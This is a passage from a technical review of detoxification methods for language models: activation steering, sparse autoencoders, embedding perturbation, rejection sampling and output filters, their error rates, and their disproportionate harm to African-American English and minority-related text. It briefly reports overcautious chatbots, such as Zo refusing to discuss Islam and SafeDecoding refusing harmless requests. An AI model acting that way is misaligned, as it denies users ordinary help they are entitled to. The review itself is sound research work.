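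Changing the last layer's activations $h$ is closely related to controlled decoding. If the matrix $W$ turns $h$ into logits, projection changes the logits from $Wh$ to $Wh - \beta WPh$. This change is finite, so it can't reduce an offensive word's probability to zero, and neither can steering at earlier layers.

### Steering only some tokens

Most of what a model writes is harmless, and steering harmless text can make it worse. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-2-2B away from toxicity while it answered ordinary instructions. When they steered every token, the perplexity of the answers rose from 23.0 to 41.2, and the answers became more repetitive. Two language models used as judges rated the steered answer better than the unsteered one only 43% and 45% of the time.

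Steering a random half of the tokens limited perplexity to 30.2, while CLABS, a method that selects which tokens to steer, limited it to 23.9. CLABS measures how far each activation lies in the non-toxic direction and keeps a running average of any recent shortfall. The larger that average, the more likely CLABS is to steer the next token. It also reduced toxicity more than random selection did with the same number of steered tokens. But CLABS steers to a quota, so it may steer tokens even when no toxicity has appeared.

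A gate makes steering depend on what the model is writing. In Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, the gate is a small classifier at each steered layer that estimates from a token's activation how closely it resembles toxic text. If $g(h)$ is this estimate, between 0 and 1, and $T(h)$ is the fully steered activation, the method (DSAS) uses

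$$h_{\text{new}} = (1 - g(h))\,h + g(h)\,T(h)$$

A token with an estimate of 0.05 gets a twentieth of the full change, and one with 0.95 gets nearly all of it. The classifier learns from activations averaged over whole texts, because nobody has labelled which words make each text toxic. A gate also adds a way for steering to fail, because if the classifier doesn't recognise a polite insult, steering will do almost nothing to prevent it.

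Developers can also change only some of the numbers, often called neurons, that make up an activation. *Whispering Experts* (Suau Cuadros, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) presents AurA, a method that reduces each neuron's activity in proportion to how well the neuron distinguishes toxic from non-toxic text. AurA has no strength setting to tune. It reduced toxicity by a factor of up to 2.2 while perplexity rose by 0.72. Combined with a written instruction, it reduced toxicity by a factor of 2.35 on average, compared with 1.28 for the instruction alone.

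In *GAPS*, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) select both which neurons to steer and when to steer them. They first exclude neurons whose values don't reliably differ between toxic and non-toxic text. At each token, they then steer a remaining neuron only if its current value is more typical of toxic text. For example, if a neuron averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in non-toxic text, with the same spread in both, they steer it only when its value is above 1.

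They tested this on Gemma-3 4B with ten continuations for each prompt from RealToxicityPrompts, and a RoBERTa-based classifier labelled each continuation toxic or not. The toxic share was 6.52% without steering and 3.52% with DSAS. Adding the neuron gates to DSAS lowered it to 0.48% within the same limit on lost ability. The gates helped less when Fereidouni and colleagues added them to CAST, which switches steering on or off for each token, lowering the toxic share from 3.70% to 2.14%. That combination had little effect on Wikipedia perplexity, but the average probability the model gave to correct answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 58.6% to 56.9%.

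### Sparse autoencoders

A difference between two averages can mix toxicity with other properties of the texts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to separate these properties by rewriting each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction and ideally corresponds to a single recognisable concept. *Breaking Bad Tokens* used ready-made autoencoders with about 25,000 features for GPT-2 Small and either 16,000 or 65,000 for Gemma-2-2B.

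The researchers ran a string of profane and derogatory words through each autoencoder, noted which features activated, and discarded the irrelevant ones by hand, leaving three to eight features per layer. They then tried subtracting a feature's direction from every token, from all the tokens of any input that activated it, or only from the tokens that activated it.

On 1,199 hard prompts, steering every token brought GPT-2 Small's average Detoxify toxicity score close to zero. But GPT-4o-mini, which rated a sample of 250 outputs for each setting, judged nearly all of them incoherent at steering strengths of 1.5 and above. Gemma-2-2B's text was about as fluent at the highest strength, 2.5, as it was without steering, and its average toxicity score was 0.11. The instruction-tuned version scored 0.31 without steering, and steering lowered that by up to 0.19.

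Neither model lost much accuracy on seven standard tests, although GPT-2 Small could no longer write coherently at that steering strength. Such tests mostly require a model to choose between given answers, so they can miss serious damage to its writing, and a developer needs to check both test accuracy and writing quality.

Setting a toxic feature to zero lowered Gemma's average toxicity score by 0.05 to 0.08, less than subtracting the feature's direction did. A larger dictionary of 65,000 features spread toxicity over several narrower features, and steering with the best one left the score 0.062 higher than with the smaller dictionary. Using all the toxic features together nearly closed that gap.

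The researchers acknowledge that they concentrated on English profanity, vulgarity and derogatory remarks. Because they found the features using a list of such words, a politely worded insult may not activate any of those features.

### Steering as a control problem

A change at one layer affects every layer after it, so a developer who steers each layer separately may change the activations more than necessary. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, account for these effects on later layers. They found that a given layer responds to small changes in its input in a broadly similar way across prompts, though less so in the middle layers, so they could calculate the responses once and reuse them.

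Their method, A-LQR, applies a standard technique from control engineering that balances two aims: bringing a system close to a target and keeping the corrections small. If $w_k$ is the non-toxic direction at layer $k$, the correction added to the activation $h_k$ is

$$u_k = (s_k - w_k^{\top} h_k)\,K_k w_k$$

The term $w_k^{\top} h_k$ measures how far the activation lies in the non-toxic direction, and $s_k$ is the target for this value. The matrix $K_k$ accounts for the effects on later layers. Since $K_k$ and $w_k$ are fixed in advance, the correction is a fixed vector multiplied by the current distance from the target.

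Skifstad and colleagues had each model continue 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and counted the toxic continuations with a RoBERTa-based classifier. They repeated the test five times.

| Model | Toxic outputs, before → after | Reduction | Perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% → 0.18% | 23-fold | 9.0 → 12.3 | 54.5% → 53.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% → 0.12% | 43-fold | 6.7 → 8.4 | 66.0% → 67.1% |
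| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% → 0.12% | 27-fold | 8.3 → 9.0 | 79.4% → 78.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72% → 0.22% | 17-fold | 8.6 → 8.8 | 82.5% → 82.8% |

Skifstad and colleagues describe the reductions as about 30-fold to over 50-fold, but for these four models they range from 17-fold to 43-fold. These factors are imprecise because so few toxic outputs remain. For Llama-3-8B, 0.12% is only six texts in 5,000, and if there had been 12, the reduction would have been 21-fold.

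On Gemma-2-2B, an earlier and simpler method called Mean-AcT left 0.50% of outputs toxic with no rise in perplexity. A-LQR produced about 16 fewer toxic texts in 5,000, but perplexity was 12.3 instead of 8.7. Whether the reduction justifies the higher perplexity depends on how much harm one toxic output can do.

### Changing the numbers that represent the prompt

TIDE, Saglam and Kalogerias's method, changes the prompt's embeddings (the numbers that represent its tokens) before they reach the model's first layer. The change differs for each prompt, unlike a fixed toxic direction.

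In each round, TIDE makes 8 or 16 randomly altered copies of the embeddings, has the model continue each one, and compares the toxicity scores. If $X$ stands for the embeddings, $\Phi(X)$ for the score of the resulting continuation, $U_i$ for a random change and $\mu$ for its size, the estimated direction of rising toxicity is

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Phi(X + \mu U_i) - \Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

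TIDE makes random changes to the prompt's embeddings and uses their effect on the score to estimate which direction raises it. It then moves the embeddings the opposite way. It stops after ten rounds even if the score is still 0.5 or higher. Converting the altered embeddings back into tokens gives exactly the original prompt.

Saglam and Kalogerias tested TIDE on the 1,199 hard prompts, sampling three continuations of each at a temperature of 0.1 and scoring them with Perspective API. They report that TIDE cut the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 58.8% to 0.2% for Gemma-2-2B, from 29.5% to 0.3% for Qwen3-4B, and from 61.7% to 6.0%, or about 72 prompts, for Llama 3.1-8B. Perplexity rose from 3.5 to 5.2 for Llama and from 3.4 to 4.6 for Gemma, but hardly changed for Qwen. On a separate set of mostly harmless prompts, TIDE had almost no effect on fluency. Saglam and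 Kalogerias did not report tests of general ability.

TIDE took an average of nine seconds per prompt on Llama, during which it generated and scored roughly 50 trial continuations. RAD took one second. Saglam and Kalogerias didn't compare TIDE with the natural alternative of drawing 50 ordinary continuations and keeping the least toxic. TIDE would probably do better at a temperature of 0.1, where those continuations would be very similar, but its advantage is less certain at 1.0. TIDE also needs a toxicity scorer whenever the model runs, so anyone who relies on Perspective API for this will have to replace it.

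### Comparing the results and the access required

The studies use different metrics. Three report toxicity of 4%, 0.31 and 59% for an unsteered version of Gemma-2-2B.

| Method | Model | Prompts and scorer | What the figure measures | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | Mistral-7B | Hard prompts, Detoxify | Average score | 0.504 → 0.314 |
| DSAS with neuron gates | Gemma-3 4B | RealToxicityPrompts, RoBERTa | Share of single outputs | 6.52% → 0.48% |
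| Sparse autoencoder | Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | Hard prompts, Detoxify | Average score | 0.31 → 0.12 |
| A-LQR | Gemma-2-2B | Random prompts, RoBERTa | Share of single outputs | 4.16% → 0.18% |
| TIDE | Gemma-2-2B | Hard prompts, Perspective API | Share of prompts with a toxic output in three | 58.8% → 0.2% |

Only A-LQR and the neuron gates have closely comparable figures, and those come from different models. An average score of 0.12 can't be converted into a number of toxic outputs, because it could come from many texts with low scores or a few with very high ones.

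Activation steering requires more access than controlled decoding. DExperts could steer a version of GPT-3 using only the token probabilities that OpenAI revealed, but shifting a model's activations requires running the model or having its owner's cooperation. TIDE needs less access because it alters embeddings rather than layers, but it still won't work through a service that accepts only text. For most closed commercial models, only the company can use these methods.

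For those with access to the activations, applying a fixed change to them adds little computing time. Projection added about 3% to Mistral-7B's time per token, whereas DExperts must run two additional models. The preparation is harder to reuse, because a toxic direction is specific to one model and layer. Some of this work can carry over between related models, as the autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma-2-2B also worked on the instruction-tuned version.

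## Discarding offensive outputs and sampling again

A developer can score each finished text with a classifier, discard any that fails, and generate another, without changing how the model generates text. Statisticians call this rejection sampling. It requires access only to the model's output, so it also works on closed commercial models.

### Up to four attempts

Welbl and colleagues tested this in 2021 on their 1.4-billion-parameter model. They produced each output as follows:

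1. The model writes a draft.
2. A separate classifier gives the draft a toxicity score between 0 and 1.
3. If the score is below 0.01, the software returns the draft. If not, the model writes another, up to four in total.
4. If all four drafts score 0.01 or higher, the software returns the one with the lowest score.

The classifier was a BERT model further trained on online comments to predict the share of annotators who had called each comment toxic. A threshold of 0.01 is therefore very strict, since that score roughly means that one reader in a hundred would call the text toxic.

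The table shows the toxicity probability for 25 outputs per prompt. The data filter is the strictest one tested, which removed every training document that scored above 0.05.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Data filter | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Rejection sampling | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Rejection sampling and data filter | 0.08 | 0.01 |
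| All three | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Rejection sampling did better than either of the other methods alone, and it required no new training of the language model. Even so, almost a third of the toxic prompts led to at least one toxic output. Some of these were probably false alarms by Perspective API, given how the study's human raters judged high-scoring outputs.

When the researchers allowed up to 100 tokens and cut unfinished sentences, rejection sampling alone still left a toxicity probability of 0.29 on toxic prompts, so stopping after 20 tokens doesn't explain the toxicity that remains. On non-toxic prompts, the probability fell to 0.02. Raters found the filtered text about as grammatical and comprehensible as the unfiltered text, which is unsurprising because the model could have produced every returned text without the filter.

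### What the classifier lets through

The classifier's errors determine how much toxic text remains. If $r$ is again the toxic share of drafts, $h$ the classifier's catch rate and $f$ its false-alarm rate, and the model can try as often as necessary, the toxic share of accepted outputs is

$$\frac{r(1-h)}{r(1-h) + (1-r)(1-f)}$$

Suppose 3% of drafts are toxic, and the classifier misses 10% of those and wrongly rejects 5% of the clean ones. Out of 10,000 drafts, 300 are toxic and 9,700 are clean. The classifier accepts 30 of the toxic drafts and 9,215 of the clean ones, so 30 of the 9,245 accepted outputs, or about 0.32%, are toxic.

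Halving the classifier's miss rate would roughly halve this figure, to 0.16%. Allowing more attempts can't lower it, because the software returns a toxic draft as soon as the classifier misses one. Eliminating wrongful rejections would barely change it, because they mostly add computing time, but the model would then need only 1.08 attempts per output on average.

Capping the number of attempts lets more offensive output through, because the software must return something even when the classifier has rejected every draft. This almost never happens at an average rate of 3%, but toxic outputs cluster on certain prompts, where the cap has a large effect. The next table uses the same classifier throughout and assumes that the software returns one of the rejected drafts at random when all four fail.

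| Toxic share of drafts | Toxic share of outputs, no cap | Chance that all four drafts fail | Toxic share of outputs, cap of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.32% | 0.003% | 0.33% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 5% | 14% |
| 80% | 30% | 28% | 49% |
| 95% | 67% | 54% | 85% |

Returning the lowest-scoring draft helps only a little. At 80%, all four rejected drafts are toxic about 95% of the time, so even a perfect choice among them would lower the toxic share from 49% to 48%. Returning a fixed message, such as an apology, would avoid the problem but give no answer.

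A model that writes fewer toxic drafts gives the classifier fewer chances to miss one, and is less likely to produce four toxic drafts in a row. This probably explains much of the gap between toxic and non-toxic prompts in the 2021 results, and why filtering the training data helped so much.

### How a small loss can hide a biased filter

Researchers often check whether detoxification has damaged a model by measuring its loss per token (the natural logarithm of perplexity) on human-written text. Welbl and colleagues proved that a filter can drastically change what a model writes while barely affecting this loss.

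Their proof concerns a version of rejection sampling with no cap on attempts. The software accepts every text that passes the classifier. It also accepts a flagged text with a small probability $\varepsilon$, so that it can't go on rejecting forever. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the model writes text $x$, the probability after filtering is

$$p_{\text{new}}(x) = \frac{p(x)\,c(x)}{Z}$$

Here $c(x)$ is 1 for a text that passes and $\varepsilon$ for a flagged one, and $Z$ is the share of all drafts that the software accepts. Since $Z$ can't exceed 1, $p_{\text{new}}(x)$ is never less than $\varepsilon\,p(x)$. Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens $n$ gives

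$$\text{increase in loss per token} \le \frac{-\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

With $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, the filter makes flagged text 100 million times less likely relative to the texts that pass, but the loss on a text of 1,000 tokens rises by at most 18.4/1,000, or about 0.018, because the loss averages this single reduction over every token. By comparison, the loss of an otherwise similar model with 417 million parameters was 0.25 higher than that of the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

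The bound holds for any classifier, however biased. Welbl and colleagues give the example of one that flags every text mentioning a female actor. The filtered model would almost never write about actresses, but its loss on 1,000-token articles about them would rise by no more than 0.018. If such articles made up 1% of the test set, the average loss would rise by less than 0.0002. So a small rise in loss on text about one group doesn't rule out bias, although a large rise is evidence of it.

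Their measurements show how easily this could happen. With a rejection threshold of 0.1, they estimated that the loss rose by at most 0.03 on sentences about African Americans and 0.01 on sentences about European Americans. Both figures look small, but under their method only flagged sentences add to the loss, so the classifier probably flagged about three times as many sentences about African Americans. The ratio is rough because the published figures are rounded and the sentences may differ in length.

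### Blocking instead of sampling again

Commercial services often block a flagged reply rather than replace it. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service runs both the user's prompt and the model's reply through several classifiers. If they find harmful content, the customer's software receives either an error or a reply marked as filtered. Customers can set the severity at which filtering starts, separately for prompts and replies, so two products built on the same model can have different rates of offensive output.

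Blocking removes the forced choice but makes false alarms worse for users. With the classifier in the example above, the service would block 755 of every 10,000 replies, and 485 of those would be harmless. Rejection sampling would usually replace a harmless reply with another one after a short delay, whereas blocking leaves the user without an answer.

Checking twice can reduce false alarms. In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a classifier that takes little compute screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that this line of work led to a system that refuses 0.05% of live traffic. The previous generation wrongly flagged 0.38% of legitimate queries, or about one in 260, according to United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*. Anthropic built these classifiers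 to stop people from extracting dangerous information, so the figures don't show how well they would catch offensive language.

Chatbots usually display a reply as the model writes it, which makes filtering harder. The company can hold back the whole reply until a classifier has checked it, but then the user has to wait. Alternatively, a classifier can score the reply after each token and stop it partway. Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, point out that scoring unfinished replies adds two kinds of error: the classifier may stop a reply that would have been harmless, or it may stop a harmful one only after the user has read the most harmful part. Their classifier stops a reply when one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row each score at least 0.70.

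They also found that their first version made little use of the reply. In tests that paired a safe and an unsafe reply to the same prompt, it got only 13.9% of the pairs right. Nearly all the unsafe replies in its training data were harmful from the first token, so it could do well in training using only the prompt. A filter with this fault would block a polite objection to a racist message. Further training on about 106,000 replies, many of which turned harmful partway through, reduced false alarms by 38%.

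### Published error rates

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 23 output filters on 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless replies, all meant to be clear cases. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) used a test set that includes borderline cases and set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the harmless replies. The table gives some of their results. The last column applies the formula above to a model whose drafts are toxic 3% of the time, assuming the same error rates for offensive text.

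| Classifier | Test set | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies flagged | Toxic share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Clear cases | 4.2% | 0.0% | 0.13% |
| Ministral 3B, a general model | Clear cases | 3.9% | 6.9% | 0.13% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Clear cases | 17.7% | 2.7% | 0.56% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Clear cases | 30.1% | 0.7% | 0.93% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | Clear cases | 82.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
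| Iris Content Guard | Borderline cases included | 6.8% | 5% | 0.22% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Borderline cases included | 33.7% | 5% | 1.1% |

Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B missed eight times as many harmful replies on the second test as on the first. The second test's borderline cases are harder, and it judged the model by Iris Content Guard's policy rather than the model's own. A developer therefore can't expect the miss rate from one published test to hold elsewhere.

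Choosing a threshold means trading misses against false alarms. When Ovalle and colleagues let Iris Content Guard flag 10% of harmless replies instead of 5%, its miss rate fell from 6.8% to 2.5%, which would lower the toxic share in the example from 0.22% to 0.09%. They designed it to pick out logged conversations for people to review, where a false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time but doesn't deprive a user of an answer.

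These tests provide little evidence about offensive language in particular. Iris Content Guard caught 56 of 59 hateful or harassing replies, but with so few examples its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 14%. Waibl and colleagues left hate speech out of their output test. Most of their hateful prompts were statements, and models tended to agree with them without adding anything new. Qian and Yan tried to prevent this kind of agreement in chatbots.

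Miss rates were higher in tests that include more hate speech. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) ran four safety classifiers on six older test sets, including ToxiGen. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items, and the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. Hu also tested general models on the same task. One of them, OLMo-2-7B, flagged only about 10% of harmless items but missed 54% of harmful ones, including a slur-free statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools.

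Commercial moderation services have the same weakness. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that every service it examined let through too much implicit hate. It also found that the services, like Perspective API, often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to recognise hate speech.

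## Choosing how strongly to steer

Most steering methods have a strength setting, and raising it usually makes offensive outputs rarer. Developers stop well short of the maximum because stronger steering also makes the text less fluent and less relevant. The damage is worst for text in some dialects and text about some groups of people, and an average over all users can hide this.

### What stronger steering does to the text

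PREADD steers away from whatever a toxic prefix makes more likely. Pei and colleagues ran it at eight strengths on their 1,000 toxic prompts. They measured perplexity with GPT-3, and relevance by how close each continuation was in meaning to its prompt. PREADD's strengths are negative when it steers away from something, but the table leaves out the minus sign.

| Strength | Average toxicity | Perplexity | Relevance |
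|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unsteered) | 0.375 | 63 | 0.272 |
| 0.5 | 0.329 | 61 | 0.256 |
| 1 | 0.299 | 69 | 0.250 |
| 1.5 | 0.272 | 74 | 0.242 |
| 2 | 0.274 | 83 | 0.232 |
| 2.5 | 0.253 | 82 | 0.229 |
| 3 | 0.236 | 97 | 0.218 |
| 4 | 0.230 | 139 | 0.208 |
| 5 | 0.213 | 198 | 0.202 |

Increasing the steering strength from 0 to 1 lowered average toxicity by 0.076 and raised perplexity by about 6. Increasing it from 3 to 5 lowered toxicity by only 0.023 and raised perplexity by about 102. Pei and colleagues report that strengths above about 2.5 tend to produce degenerate text because the method starts to promote nonsensical tokens.

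This happens because PREADD uses the strength as an exponent on the ratio between a token's probabilities without and with the toxic prefix. Suppose a garbled token has a probability of one in a million without the prefix and one in ten million with it. Its weight is only 0.00001 at a strength of 1 but rises to 0.1 at a strength of 5, enough to compete with ordinary words. Removing improbable tokens before steering would prevent this, but Pei and colleagues sampled from the full vocabulary.

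Steering too strongly can even make it less effective. PREADD succeeded in turning positive film reviews negative 63% of the time at a strength of 2, but only 41% at 4. Suau Cuadros and colleagues found that switching off a few of the neurons most associated with toxicity reduced toxicity, but switching off more soon raised both toxicity and perplexity, although Mistral-7B behaved differently.

DExperts avoids some of this trouble by choosing only among the base model's more likely tokens. Liu and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 1.0 to 2.2 on 1,000 non-toxic prompts and found that toxicity fell and perplexity rose smoothly as $\alpha$ increased. They chose 2.0 for their main comparison. Because the range is narrow, these results don't rule out a collapse at higher strengths.

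In *Beyond a Global Norm*, Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026) tested newer versions of these methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They wanted each response to match the level of toxicity a particular user accepts, so they measured how far steering moved the response's toxicity scores towards those of the user's favourite response. Their version of DExperts uses prefixes in place of trained guides. The other method in the table lowers the logits of tokens that the classifier Detoxify scores as toxic.

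| Method | Strength | Closer to the user's favourite | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts with prefixes | 0.25 | −24.8% | 2.7 |
| | 1.0 | −4.1% | 2.7 |
| | 2.0 | 8.6% | 2.8 |
| | 2.2 | 2.1% | 2.9 |
| Classifier-guided | 1,000 | 21.3% | 2.4 |
| | 10,000 | 33.6% | 2.6 |
| | 15,000 | 26.8% | 7.5 |
| | 30,000 | 30.9% | 11.7 |

With the classifier, perplexity nearly tripled between strengths of 10,000 and 15,000, and the responses got no closer to the target. A developer who had tested only up to 10,000 would have had no warning of this. The results are also noisy. DExperts with prefixes scored 2.1% at a strength of 2.2 in this run of 200 prompts, but averaged 28.9% at the same strength over the three final runs. One run of 200 prompts is too small to show whether 2.0 or 2.2 is better.

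According to *DESTEIN* (2024), methods that change logits inevitably collapse at high steering strengths, while its own method, which shifts activations, holds up until its toxicity figure falls to 0.030. The paper calls that level imperceptible to humans, but a few very offensive texts can remain even when the overall figure is low.

A strength that works for one model can't always be copied to another. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) steered the activations of four models and chose the strength for each that best preserved its fluency and accuracy. The chosen strengths were 30 for a 355-million-parameter GPT-2, 5 for Mistral-7B, 3 for Gemma-2-2B and 2 for Llama-3.1-8B. The number of components steered also matters. *CausalDetox* (2026) steers selected attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. Steering 72 heads of Llama-3-8B instead of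 18 lowered toxicity from 0.263 to 0.145 with little effect on perplexity.

Some methods let the developer set a limit on estimated toxicity instead of a steering strength. MERA calculates the smallest change to the activations that brings a classifier's estimate of toxicity below a chosen threshold, and leaves tokens already below it unchanged. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared MERA with their own gated method, DSAS, and found that DSAS preserved more of the model's ability for the same reduction in toxicity, though both methods require the developer to choose a number.

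### Who bears the cost

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) examined whose language a model handles worse after detoxification. They applied PPLM, GeDi and further training on non-toxic comments to a medium-sized GPT-2, then measured how well each version predicted harmless tweets. Some tweets were in African-American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. Others expressed the same messages in what the researchers call White-Aligned English. A third set contained words that refer to minorities, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

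All three methods made the model worse at predicting harmless text, and much more so for the African-American English tweets and the tweets mentioning minorities. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and 4.3 on the tweets mentioning minorities. Some of the rise probably came from training on online comments and testing on tweets, but that doesn't explain why it was so uneven.

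Before steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English, and the ratio climbed to almost 400 as Xu and colleagues raised GeDi's strength, $\omega$. That figure overstates what a user would notice, because perplexity can multiply many times over when the steered model gives almost no probability to a few words. At GeDi's recommended strength of 30, perplexity was close to infinite, so Xu and colleagues used 0.3 for their main comparison.

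They therefore also had crowdworkers compare steered and unsteered continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect. This test added a fourth method, which generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic. The workers found all four methods less toxic than plain GPT-2, but the steered text was consistently worse in topic, fluency and style when the prompt was in African-American English. The workers preferred GeDi's continuation for staying on topic only half as often with those prompts as with White-Aligned ones. The size of the difference is uncertain with so few prompts, but its direction was the same on every measure.

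Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind found the same pattern with a different method, removing toxic documents from the training data. Their standard model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised the loss for both, but more for the women. It also harmed predictions of text about minority ethnic groups more than predictions of text about European Americans. The harm was greatest for text about Hispanic Americans, which the standard model had predicted best of any group, so the model's existing weaknesses don't fully explain the damage.

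African-American English had been a weakness from the start, with a loss of 5.53 against 4.77 for White-Aligned English, probably because only 0.07% of the training documents were in the dialect. Filtering widened that gap too. Welbl and colleagues then used tweets in both dialects as prompts:

| Measure | Model | African-American English | White-Aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity probability, by Perspective API | Standard | 0.72 | 0.59 |
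| | Strictest data filter | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Average rating by people | Standard | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| | Strictest data filter | 0.02 | 0.04 |

By the automatic scores, filtering helped both groups, but speakers of African-American English were still more likely to get an offensive reply. The gap shrank from 13 points to 8, but the ratio between the two rates grew from 1.2 to 1.6. Human raters saw no such gap, which suggests that at least part of it came from the classifier. They rated only 100 outputs for each combination of model and dialect, though, so they could have missed a difference of several points.

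A detoxified model can also avoid a subject altogether. Xu and colleagues cite Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that would discuss Christianity but not Islam. Such a model is useless to a Muslim user with an ordinary question about a religious holiday, but it does well on the standard test because changing the subject or refusing to answer gets a low toxicity score. SafeDecoding, which appears to refuse some harmless requests, would also do well on that test.

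### How the classifier's errors reach the text

Some classifier errors come from the people who label the training comments. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts a 2019 finding by Sap and colleagues that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive when they were in African-American English. Annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were much less likely to call it offensive, so some of the labels reflect unfamiliarity with the dialect. Words for minorities also often cause false positives.

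Strong steering turns a small error by the guide into a large one. Suppose GeDi's guide gives a neutral word a 50% chance of belonging to non-toxic text, and gives a harmless word for a minority 45%. At $\omega = 0.3$, the second word's weight falls by only 3% relative to the first. At $\omega = 30$, it falls by a factor of $(0.50/0.45)^{30}$, or about 24, so the model will rarely write the word even though the guide scored it only slightly lower. DExperts has the same weakness, since its $\alpha$ is also an exponent. If the anti-expert is twice as likely as the expert to use a harmless word, then at $\alpha = 2$ the word's weight falls to a quarter.

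The error occurs with more than one detoxification method. Further training on non-toxic comments reproduces it because the training set contains too little of the dialect, and output filters reproduce it by rejecting harmless drafts. Xu and colleagues expect written prefixes to show the same bias, but they didn't test any.

### Would a less biased classifier help?

If the damage comes from the classifier's errors, a better classifier should reduce it. Welbl and colleagues make this argument themselves, calling the trade-off "not necessarily unavoidable". The argument is reasonable, because the steering formulas contain no term for dialect or identity. Xu and colleagues were less hopeful in 2021, noting that better labels cost more and that the best methods of removing bias from classifiers were still far from perfect.

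Five years later, *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* concludes that current techniques can still suppress legitimate dialect, text that switches between languages, and expressions of identity. Diaconescu and colleagues found that all seven of their methods improved the match with users' preferences on average, by 28% to 47%, but the best method differed between racial groups. One method, which has another model rewrite the prompt in more neutral words, made the match worse for mixed-race users. Because some groups were small and the scores came from Perspective API, the result is better evidence against relying on averages than against any one method.

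Some evidence points the other way. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B with an "uncensored" version, using questions in African-American English. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy but made the explanations simpler, raising a standard readability score by 11%. The paper interprets this as evidence that safeguards moderate a model's tendency to talk down to speakers of the dialect. That may be right, but the comparison covers only answers to African-American English, so the uncensored model may write more simply for everyone. The comparison also concerns safety training, not steering.

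None of these studies repeats the 2021 experiments with a less biased classifier and a current model, which would be the most direct test. Until someone does, a developer should assume that steering still has the drawback found in 2021 and measure it.

### Running time

Speed also limits the choice. Liu and colleagues timed several methods on the same graphics processor, writing up to 20 tokens:

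| Method | Seconds per text | Compared with GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.094 | 1 |
| DExperts, small guides | 0.186 | 2.0 |
| DExperts, medium guides | 0.240 | 2.6 |
| GeDi | 0.276 | 2.9 |
| DExperts, large guides | 0.334 | 3.6 |
| PPLM | 25.39 | 270 |

The reported decoding time for DExperts is two to three times that of its base model, which slightly understates the time for the version with large guides. The small guides are the better choice if speed matters. They also reduced toxicity slightly more, although the text was less fluent.

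Estimates of how much PPLM slows text generation vary widely. Gehman and colleagues needed 14 seconds per text, against 0.2 for plain GPT-2, a factor of 70. *Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2025) measured a factor of 85, and *Leashing the Inner Demons* measured 7.7. PPLM repeats its adjustment several times for each token, and differences in the number of repetitions probably explain much of the variation.

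Stronger steering can make PPLM slower. The same is true of rejection sampling, where a stricter threshold requires more drafts. With DExperts, GeDi and PREADD, the strength is a number in a formula, so raising it takes no extra time. TIDE's running time depends on the prompt. Saglam and Kalogerias report a mean of nine seconds on Llama 3.1-8B but a median of just over three, because a few very toxic prompts need many rounds.

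A slow method is also hard to tune. Liu and colleagues chose PPLM's settings using only twenty prompts, which may help explain why it did so badly in their comparison. Preparation takes time as well. Lu and colleagues spent about 23.5 hours on one graphics processor training toxic copies of four base models for DExperts. Their method, UniDetox, needed one toxic copy, which took 2.5 hours to train.

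### A procedure

A developer can choose a strength in six steps:

1. **Set the tolerated rate first.** Decide what share of single outputs may be offensive in the judgement of people, and how much loss of fluency is acceptable. Doing this before seeing any results makes it harder to adjust the standard to fit them.
2. **Test a range of strengths, including zero.** Keep the model, temperature and prompts the same throughout. Niu and colleagues tried every whole number from 1 to 9 for DetoxiGen and stopped at 5, where further increases began to bring much less benefit. Go far enough to find where the text breaks down.
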